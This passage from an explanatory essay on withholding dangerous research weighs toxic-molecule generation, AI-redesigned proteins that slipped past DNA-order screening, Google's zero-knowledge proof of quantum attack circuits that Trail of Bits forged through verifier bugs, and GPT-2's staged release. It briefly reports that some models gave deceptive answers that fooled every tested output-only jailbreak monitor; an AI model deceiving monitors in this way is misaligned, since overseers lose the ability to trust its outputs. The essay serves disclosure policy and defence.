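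"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" acknowledges that withholding its toxic molecules could achieve little, because the researchers could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Public databases contain toxicity measurements, and free software can generate molecules. A reader with the right training could therefore produce another list, perhaps a different one but just as worrying. The paper's main message, that generating such molecules was easy, was also the part most likely to interest an attacker.

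Some critics objected to publishing that message at all, because it might give the idea to people who hadn't thought of it. Others found the article alarmist. Known nerve agents are already deadly enough, and designing a molecule on a computer is much easier than obtaining the ingredients and making it without being killed. Some of the model's predictions are also probably wrong.

The second criticism weakens the first, because if making the chemical is the difficult part, the idea alone gives an attacker little. The article also reached many drug designers who, like Urbina and colleagues, had hardly considered misuse. It urged them to control access to their models and to train students in the ethics of the work. Publishing the warning was probably right, but leaving out the list made it only a little safer.

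### Proteins that slipped past DNA screening

Making a protein from a biological design usually requires DNA that encodes it. Companies make DNA to order, and many screen orders for sequences that resemble known toxins or pathogens. Screening matters because mail-order DNA can be enough to rebuild a virus, as a Canadian team showed with horsepox.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from biosecurity screening. A design program can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, much as someone might reword a text to get past a plagiarism checker. The team used openly available programs to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and the four screening tools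 they tested missed many of them. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

The project began in October 2023. The researchers treated the weakness like a software flaw, telling screening companies and government officials privately and helping to develop patches. The patched tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their function. *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

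Even after the patches, the full data and code could help someone look for the variants that still get through. The researchers therefore gave the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers according to how dangerous it is. Other researchers apply for the tier they need, experts check who they are and what they plan to do, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use and share the material.

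This arrangement resolves most of the questions that officials could not settle in 2012. IBBIS, an organisation outside any government, stores the material and vets applicants, and Microsoft gave it money to continue this work. IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of full publication, which gives other researchers a precedent.

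Wittmann and colleagues also had an easier problem. The people who most urgently need their data are those who build and study screening tools, a small group that is fairly easy to identify. The H5N1 details could have helped health officials in any country with infected birds. Because the researchers arranged restricted access before publication, the journal did not have to devise a system for it while the public argued about the paper.

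However, redaction protects only the details of the attack. An attacker can avoid the patched tools by ordering from a company that does not screen its orders, and the existence of such companies may matter more than whether the remaining gaps stay secret. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking US lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, Nextgov reported.

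### How long a missing detail stays missing

Redaction is worthwhile only if readers cannot easily replace what is missing. The botulinum sequence was hard to replace because it came from natural bacteria that few people had. If the missing item is a list of molecules from an ordinary computer program, readers can run a similar program to produce more. Wittmann and colleagues' data are somewhere in between. Anyone can redesign a protein with the same programs, but without access to a company's screening tools, it is harder to learn which variants pass.

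With capable AI, it matters more whether a missing detail can be reasoned out or has to be measured. Chen and colleagues found that models can sometimes guess a paper's main idea from its references, so leaving out a step that a specialist could reason out may protect less than it did in 2012. A measurement that requires a rare sample or months of laboratory work is still hard to guess. Some developers leave hazardous data out of the training of biological models for the same reason.

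The access list can fail too. Suppose that n people can see the details, that each has a probability p of leaking them in any year, and that their decisions are independent. Over t years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each person given the withheld details had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them each year, an invented figure, a list of 20 people would have an 18% chance of a leak over ten years. A list of 200 would have an 86% chance. This calculation leaves out hackers, who could steal all the details at once from the organisation that stores them. It also treats everyone on the list as equally careful, although one careless laboratory can cause most of the risk.

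Giving the details to a short list of people is safer but shuts out more of those who could use them to build defences. The H5N1 research was a poor candidate for redaction partly because its details were most valuable if hundreds of people in many countries had them. A long list is less of a problem when the details need to stay secret only briefly, for instance until companies install a patch.

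Someone also has to decide when to stop vetting applicants. If other researchers publish the missing detail, or a treatment removes the danger, vetting only slows honest work. If the danger remains, the organisation must continue to answer requests, check that users follow their agreements and replace staff who leave, long after the original researchers have moved on. A research team that cannot arrange this should probably not promise access on request, and should instead either publish the detail or withhold it from everyone until a stated date or event.

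## Letting others check a result whose details are withheld

If researchers withhold the details of a result, readers must either trust them or ignore the claim. The scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin's sequence in 2013 were wrong about how dangerous it was, and few others could check. The same problem arises when a company announces a new attack without giving details, or says a model is safe but keeps the tests private. In March 2026 Google tried an unusual solution, using a zero-knowledge proof for a result about breaking encryption.

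### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The security company Trail of Bits gives a toy example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program takes two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 gets the answer 5 and a proof that the program produced it. Anyone can verify the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

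Proving that a program ran on a secret, without revealing the secret, is useful when the program is a test that few secrets could pass. For instance, the secret might be a design for a machine, and the program might simulate the machine on thousands of inputs and stop at the first wrong answer. A proof that the program reached the end then shows that someone has a design that works on all of those inputs.

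The software that makes the proof records every step of the program's run. Each step follows from the one before by fixed rules, so the software can express the run as mathematical relationships and prove that they all hold without revealing the secret input. This takes a lot of computing power because the proof has to cover every step.

### What Google proved

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key and a public key calculated from it, and ordinary computers cannot feasibly calculate the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a computer, but researchers keep finding ways to do the calculation with a smaller one.

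*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two new circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either one, almost 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. With some of the work done in advance, it could find a private key in about nine minutes, slightly less than Bitcoin usually takes to record a payment.

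The Google team had published its earlier circuits in full, but this time it published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way.

The proof covers only one part of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. For the version with fewer qubits, it shows that the team has a point-addition circuit that:

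- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates on average and 17 million operations in total
- gives the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs

Readers can work out the cost of the whole attack from these limits, because the rest of it is standard. The attack performs 28 point additions, and each also needs three table lookups of 2¹⁶ gates:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates

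The lookups add 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both figures are within the limits that Babbush and colleagues announced.

A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing all 9,024 tests. An error rate of 1% is acceptable because it makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. The team could get new inputs by making a trivial change to the circuit, but no realistic number of attempts would overcome odds of 1 in 2¹³⁰. Retrying does help with rarer errors, since a circuit that fails on one input in a thousand would pass about once in 8,000 attempts. The proof therefore shows only that the circuit is right on nearly all inputs.

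The proof does not cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes. These depend on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

### Google's reasons for withholding the circuits

Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the proof let others verify the danger without giving criminals a roadmap. They had discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

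Defenders need to know how large a quantum computer must be to break their encryption, because they have to replace the encryption before anyone builds one. If they overestimate the size, they may wait too long. But they don't need to see the circuit to decide when to switch. Babbush and colleagues compared their approach to coordinated disclosure of software flaws, in which researchers often wait longer to publish problems that are hard to fix. Replacing a cryptocurrency's encryption is especially hard because its users must agree on the change. Some coins can't be moved to new encryption because their owners have lost the keys.

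A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so a false or unsupported claim that someone can break it could itself do damage. Google therefore had reason to offer a proof of its numbers rather than just announce them. Security specialists also wanted evidence. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a discussion on a NIST cryptography mailing list, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the work. Simon usually doubted attacks whose details were secret and which no existing computer could run. Another participant replied that, for this kind of claim, the proof was arguably stronger than peer review.

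### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof for a circuit that could not run on any quantum computer, and Google's original verification software accepted the proof. The circuit appeared to be much better than Google's and to need 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates.

Trail of Bits found bugs in the program that tested the circuits. To save computing time, the program did not check that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid code. With a carefully chosen invalid code, Trail of Bits got the program to perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. Its forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as input and output, which let the circuit erase information in a way that quantum mechanics forbids.

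Google's scientific claims were unaffected, and it fixed the bugs and replaced its proofs. Until it did, nobody could tell from the proof alone whether Google had a real circuit or had exploited the same bugs. The cryptography had worked correctly, since the program really had accepted Trail of Bits' input. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the need for trust. Readers who would otherwise trust scientific experts have to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead.

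Outsiders can at least inspect the program. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its testing code with thorough instructions, which partly made up for keeping the circuit secret.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June 2026, the French researcher Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar resources to Google's, with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design and comes with code, because Schrottenloher wanted others to be able to reproduce the result fully.

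Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explained that the proof had been a compromise. Gidney had wanted to publish the improvement, but others worried that a quantum computer might arrive before some companies, especially hardware makers, had replaced their encryption. Gidney thought this unlikely but put the chance of such a computer existing within years above 10%.

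The team had not expected the secret to last the year. The most computationally demanding step in the attack is a multiplication, and a few months earlier the team had published a better way to do it in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and applied the idea. Withholding one result may therefore require withholding others that look harmless.

More than 100 people, working with AI agents, soon took part in an open contest to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates needed for point addition. The contest scored entries with the program that Google had written for its proof, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. According to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026),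 the leading circuit on 12 November used 1,227 qubits and 722,917 Toffoli gates, for a score less than a third of Google's.

These scores make the contest circuits look somewhat better than they are. The contest fixes one of the two points in advance, which makes addition easier than in a real attack. When Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to remove this advantage, its score was about a third below Google's, although other differences in the rules make the comparison inexact. Contestants could also keep making trivial changes until they got favourable test inputs. About half of the changes that Long and colleagues audited included such a retry.

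### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share such research.

First, announcing that details are being withheld attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to the contest.

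Gidney also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google's proof helped rivals even more, since it showed exactly what level of resource use to aim for. Rivals could also use the published program to test each attempt automatically, which is especially useful for AI agents that can make thousands of attempts.

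Finally, a proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a criminal or government could threaten them until they reveal it. This danger was small in 2026, when nobody had a computer that could run the circuits. Gidney thought it would be idiotic to publish a proof once someone had such a computer.

The evidence favours Google on one point, since defenders did respond without seeing the circuits. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare told Ostrovsky (2026) that his company would have to speed up its work considerably. But he was also reacting to a paper that the quantum computing company Oratomic released at the same time, so it is unclear how much the proof contributed.

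Withholding the circuits did little to stop attackers. Attackers cannot use any circuit until they have a quantum computer, so the circuits needed to stay secret for years, but the secret lasted only two months. Another participant in the NIST discussion pointed out that anyone who could build such a machine could probably also hire people to design the circuit. Aaronson had compared Google's decision with that of physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and kept the answer secret. Security experts had replied that decades of experience in their field had taught them to publish.

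This is only one case, and an idea that did not follow from the same team's earlier papers might have stayed secret longer. Gidney's first two reasons also apply to any announcement that leaves out the details, with or without a proof. Saying nothing would have avoided both problems, but defenders would have kept planning with outdated estimates.

A proof could be more useful when the details have to stay secret for only a few weeks. Someone who finds a software flaw could prove that an attack works while the maker prepares a patch, then publish the details. Researchers have shown that such proofs are possible, but the flaws they used appear to have been public already, according to Babbush and colleagues. Trail of Bits adds that defenders still need the details eventually.

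The method also needs a program that can decide whether the claim is true. A program can check whether a circuit adds two points correctly, but it can't reliably check whether a new molecule is poisonous or whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore poorly suited to many of the most worrying results in AI and biology.

### Time-stamped deposits

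Researchers who withhold a result also risk losing credit for it. Gidney had found the better circuit about a year before Schrottenloher published, but would have had difficulty showing this without the proof. A time-stamped deposit is a simpler way to establish who was first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram and revealing the meaning later.

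Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, propose that AI laboratories routinely make such deposits. Researchers with a potentially dangerous finding would write a full paper, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they withheld it. They would publish both if another team published a very similar finding. If nobody did so within a set period, they could choose to publish anyway.

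Under these rules, Google would have released its own circuits after Schrottenloher's paper, since keeping them secret no longer protected anyone. An unannounced deposit also avoids Gidney's first two problems, because rivals don't learn that there is anything to find. But defenders don't learn about the danger either, and nobody outside can check the result. A time stamp proves only that a document existed on a certain date, and the document may be wrong.

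Wasil and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The first team would probably have to share citations and press coverage with the second. Someone must decide whether two findings are similar enough to trigger release, and papers that could help safety research might stay in the repository. They suggest letting researchers appeal for permission to publish if the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Outside checkers and narrower claims

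A trusted outsider can also read the withheld evidence and report on it. Moussouris did this when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak report. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an expert's review can show how much a finding matters. But the public has to trust the expert, and in this case Anthropic had chosen Moussouris.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS organise such checks for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, has adequate safeguards or stays below some threshold of danger. Governments and companies rely on these claims, yet outsiders often can't repeat the tests behind them. In most of machine learning, by contrast, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more.

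The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can make a model's scores misleading. Other studies suggest that the tests themselves can be unreliable. One found that comparisons of how often attacks succeed on different models may reflect how researchers measured success rather than how good the attacks were. Another found that some models gave deceptive answers that fooled every tested jailbreak monitor that looked only at outputs.

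Even a fairly open developer may not publish enough for outsiders to check its claims. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and outside groups evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders still could not reproduce the company's main safety claims.

This evidence shows that readers often cannot check safety claims, but not how many of the claims are wrong. The transparency index also covers much more than safety tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues rank the most consequential claims as the least reproducible, but they based this ranking on judgement rather than measurement.

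Under their proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. They would then place each claim in one of three tiers. The examples below are adapted from an imaginary paper about whether a model could help someone make weapons.

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What authors may conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
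| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports | Training raised the refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94% |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a summary for the public | A strong but qualified claim | The model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background information only | Ninety days of monitoring found no rise in incidents |

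Authors who refuse even a confidential check could still describe their results but could not use them to argue that a model is safe to release. Reviewers could reject a tier that seemed unjustified.

Confidential checks would start in the second year, with at most five papers per conference. A panel of five to seven academics and staff from national AI safety institutes would examine the evidence and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked with the companies whose claims they would check. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with a paper's authors in the previous five years, which would make the panel more independent but even harder to fill.

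Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing safety claims on their own websites, as they often do already. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give it weight. This is plausible for research papers but less so for the reports that accompany a new model, since a company about to release a model will not wait for a conference to review its report.

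The requirement to narrow claims is easier to adopt than the panel because it needs no secure computers or secrecy agreements. Ordinary reviewers could begin applying it in the first year. They would only have to decide whether the paper's conclusion depends on the hidden evidence, not whether that evidence is sound.

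## Releasing a model in stages: GPT-2

A developer who is unsure whether a model is safe to release can publish a weaker version first and see what people do with it. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI took nine months to release the full model and saw very little misuse during that time. Two students published their own copy about three months before OpenAI finished.

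### Four versions in nine months

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the individual values in a model's weights. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, described the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only the smallest, with 124 million. It also withheld the training data and the training code.

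OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It said it was not sure this was the right decision. At first it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version.

The dates and sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), OpenAI's own report on the staged release.

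| 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but they are the same models.

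### How staging was meant to work

Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to people with harmful aims too. Releasing a small version first let OpenAI learn from how people used it before deciding on the next release. The delay also gave other researchers time to build defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

OpenAI also gathered evidence on the larger versions before releasing them to the public, by giving four research groups access under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in it, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect its text.

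Before releasing the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with it, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train an equally capable model. But it never said what result would stop the next release. In August it wrote only that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan for the largest one.

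### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first tested fake news articles that people had picked as the best of a batch. About 66% of readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions. The higher figure was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles.

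In October they dropped the hand-picking, because someone producing spam on a large scale would not read every article. OpenAI generated 300 articles with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* report about a seized North Korean ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each version, 200 people read one article apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

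Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought the article had no human author.

OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. But that increase was measured against the version released in August, which had been public for two months. The August version had brought a bigger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72. Judging each stage only against the one before has the same weakness as marginal risk, because small increases add up. The survey also used a single news story and did not test whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

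### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest version of GPT-2, in tests where people had written half the texts. A larger share of its flags would be wrong in ordinary use, because people wrote most text online in 2019. If 1% of 10,000 articles come from GPT-2 and the detector is right about 95% of each kind, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written articles but also 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about one flagged article in six is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven flagged articles would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy.

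Work on detectors also showed a weakness of staged release. A detector trained on text from a large version of GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller versions, but one trained on a small version's text worked less well on text from larger ones. In one comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, a detector trained on the smallest version's text was right 79% of the time on text from the largest, compared with 96% for a detector trained on the largest version's own text. Defenders who had only the early releases would therefore have built detectors that were less accurate on text from later ones. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by publishing samples from all four versions in May, which gave defenders training data without giving attackers the largest model.

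However, samples cannot cover everything an attacker might do. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each model soon picked up the vocabulary and arguments of its sources. A detector that had not been trained on these models' output missed most of it. But the detector hardly ever flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two in a hundred texts from the same account, that would be good reason for suspicion.

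### Looking for misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, for example for spam and phishing, but Solaiman and colleagues found nobody writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the users' interest to press coverage of the announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's warning had itself created a small attention hazard.

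Watching forums can reveal misuse by amateurs, and perhaps by programmers of moderate skill, but not by governments or sophisticated criminals, whom OpenAI considered most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The lack of visible misuse was also weak evidence that the next version would be safe to release, because people who ignore a model that writes poorly may use one that writes well.

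### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, Leahy decided not to release it. Crootof (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that Leahy wanted to help establish norms for responsible release.

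Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109 on one test, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy thought the model wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2, although training it had taken at least as much hardware as OpenAI used. The difference came from training details that Leahy did not know. Withholding the model therefore protected people from very little, but Leahy still thought that someone could use it to build a better one more quickly, and that releasing it would undermine the case for caution.

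In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. It predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it.

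Gokaslan and colleagues wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile and to give defenders a model to work with. But their copy was easy to make partly because a University of Washington team had shared the code and training settings for Grover, its fake-news generator. Gokaslan and colleagues adapted these, which gave them much of what Leahy had lacked.

The dataset created by Brown graduate students has been useful for much longer than their model. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

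### The case for releasing Grover

Grover's developers disagreed with OpenAI about how much to withhold. In *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient, developer Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. First, the danger was limited, because neither Grover nor GPT-2 wrote articles as well as a person, and a propagandist would need a lot of human help to keep the text on message. Second, the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would probably build something bigger. Third, defenders needed the weights, because with further training Grover became a detector that recognised its own articles at least 92% of the time. Zellers thought that letting researchers use the model only through a restricted interface would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of their work.

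OpenAI's results partly contradict the third reason. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a much smaller model that was not built to write text, and it beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2. Samples from GPT-2 were enough to train it. But a determined attacker would retrain GPT-2 or change how it chooses words, and defenders need the weights to produce samples of these variations.

The two teams' actions differed less than their arguments. The Grover team published the smaller versions and gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams in all. Zellers found checking each applicant slow, was uncomfortable that the team had made up the rules by itself, and suggested that reviewers might one day vote on whether to release a model. The team later made the largest version available to everyone.

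### Objections to withholding GPT-2

Many academics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, and OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement. According to The Next Web, the briefings led to many stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought this criticism missed the point. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he argued that showing what is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology, and that the public had ignored warnings about such models until it saw one working.

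Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or for its own benefit. Crootof replied that a company can still describe what the model does and explain its reasons, so that others can criticise weak ones. OpenAI did this better than many companies might have, but readers could not confirm its description of the largest version of GPT-2 without access to it.

A second complaint was that withholding the model excluded the wrong people. Howard estimated that training a copy would cost up to about $100,000. A foreign government trying to influence an election could easily afford that, but small organisations could not, which would leave them with fewer tools to defend themselves. Howard still saw value in a delay of at least a couple of months and could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

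OpenAI's partnerships only partly addressed this complaint. They let some outsiders study the larger versions, but there were just four partners, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. OpenAI suggested vetting researchers only once for access to several models.

Some critics saw no real danger. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but not those that deceive people. Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows people can alter photographs, and Zhang expected readers to become just as sceptical of text. Zhang also pointed out that GPT-2's writing was often incoherent, as in OpenAI's own example, where a unicorn named for its single horn had four horns in the next sentence.

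The Cornell surveys weaken the argument from incoherence, since readers found articles credible despite their errors. The comparison with Photoshop is stronger, but it supports a short delay while the public learns what a new tool can do. Zhang accepted such a delay for especially dangerous tools, and proposed that OpenAI commit to a specific release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. A date would have reassured researchers that the delay was temporary, but OpenAI would have had to promise a release before knowing what the tests would show.

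### What the delay achieved

Looking back on the decision in June 2024, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the kinds of misuse OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better models released much later. By then they had also done less damage than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI had not listed: people filling the internet with low-quality text to make money.

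Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining what a group as skilled as itself would do with GPT-2. Few such groups exist, and misuse became common only once websites made the technology very easy to use. This is also a reason to doubt the value of releasing smaller models first, since a weaker model with a simple interface may be misused more than a stronger one that only programmers can run.

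The delay probably prevented little harm. Because the Brown students released their copy, the delay kept a model of GPT-2's full size from the public for six months rather than nine. The last step, in November, no longer protected anyone because, according to OpenAI, others had released larger language models. OpenAI said it finished the process mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

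Clark suspected that the slow release encouraged people to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. This fits the Brown students, who called their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But if OpenAI had released everything in February, people might have made fewer copies simply because they could have downloaded the original.

The delay also could not have lasted, because training costs fell sharply. Clark estimated that training the full GPT-2 cost between $50,000 and $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how anyone could train the smallest version from scratch.

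The experiment had more effect on other developers. AI21 Labs, an AI company, released only a version of its text generator no larger than models already available. Hugging Face, which develops language software, withheld some of its models and explained the limitations of its chatbot. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and research groups, started a project on publication norms. OpenAI also produced a detector, a template for sharing agreements and some of the first evidence on how people react to machine-written news. But it could have produced most of this without three intermediate versions, by giving partners early access and then releasing the full model on a fixed date.

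### From staging by size to staging by access

Since GPT-2, developers have more often staged releases by limiting who can use a model than by releasing larger and larger versions. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after that access began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years. More recently, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

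One reason for the change may be that GPT-2's size was an unusually good guide to its ability. OpenAI had trained all four versions in much the same way, so each larger one wrote somewhat better. Developers now improve models in many other ways, and a small new model can be more capable than a large old one. They may therefore learn little about the large version of a model by testing the small one.

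Staging by access lets outsiders test the model the developer intends to release, but the developer chooses the testers. Testers may worry that publishing embarrassing results will lose them access to the next model. To avoid this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could have chosen GPT-2's testers and agreed beforehand on which findings would delay the next version. OpenAI never specified any such findings.

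## Restricting who can use a model or its training data

A developer can decide who uses a model, and for what, as long as the weights stay on the developer's computers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the use of some of their most capable models, mainly because the models had become very good at breaking into software. Most developers of specialised biology models give up that control by publishing the weights. Some leave dangerous data out of the training instead, and a group of researchers wants to restrict access to the data.

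### How restricted access works

Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in 2022. The developer lets people use the software's safe abilities without giving them the software itself, so they cannot copy it, alter it or take it apart. In 2023, Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* arranged the options on a scale from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access (a website or app), API access and downloadable weights to full openness. The developer loses most of its control between API access and downloadable weights, because users then get the model itself and not just its answers.

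The first step is to host the model, so that the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests and receive answers. The developer then decides who can use the model. It may ask for little more than an email address and a payment card, or it may check a person's identity, employer and intended use.

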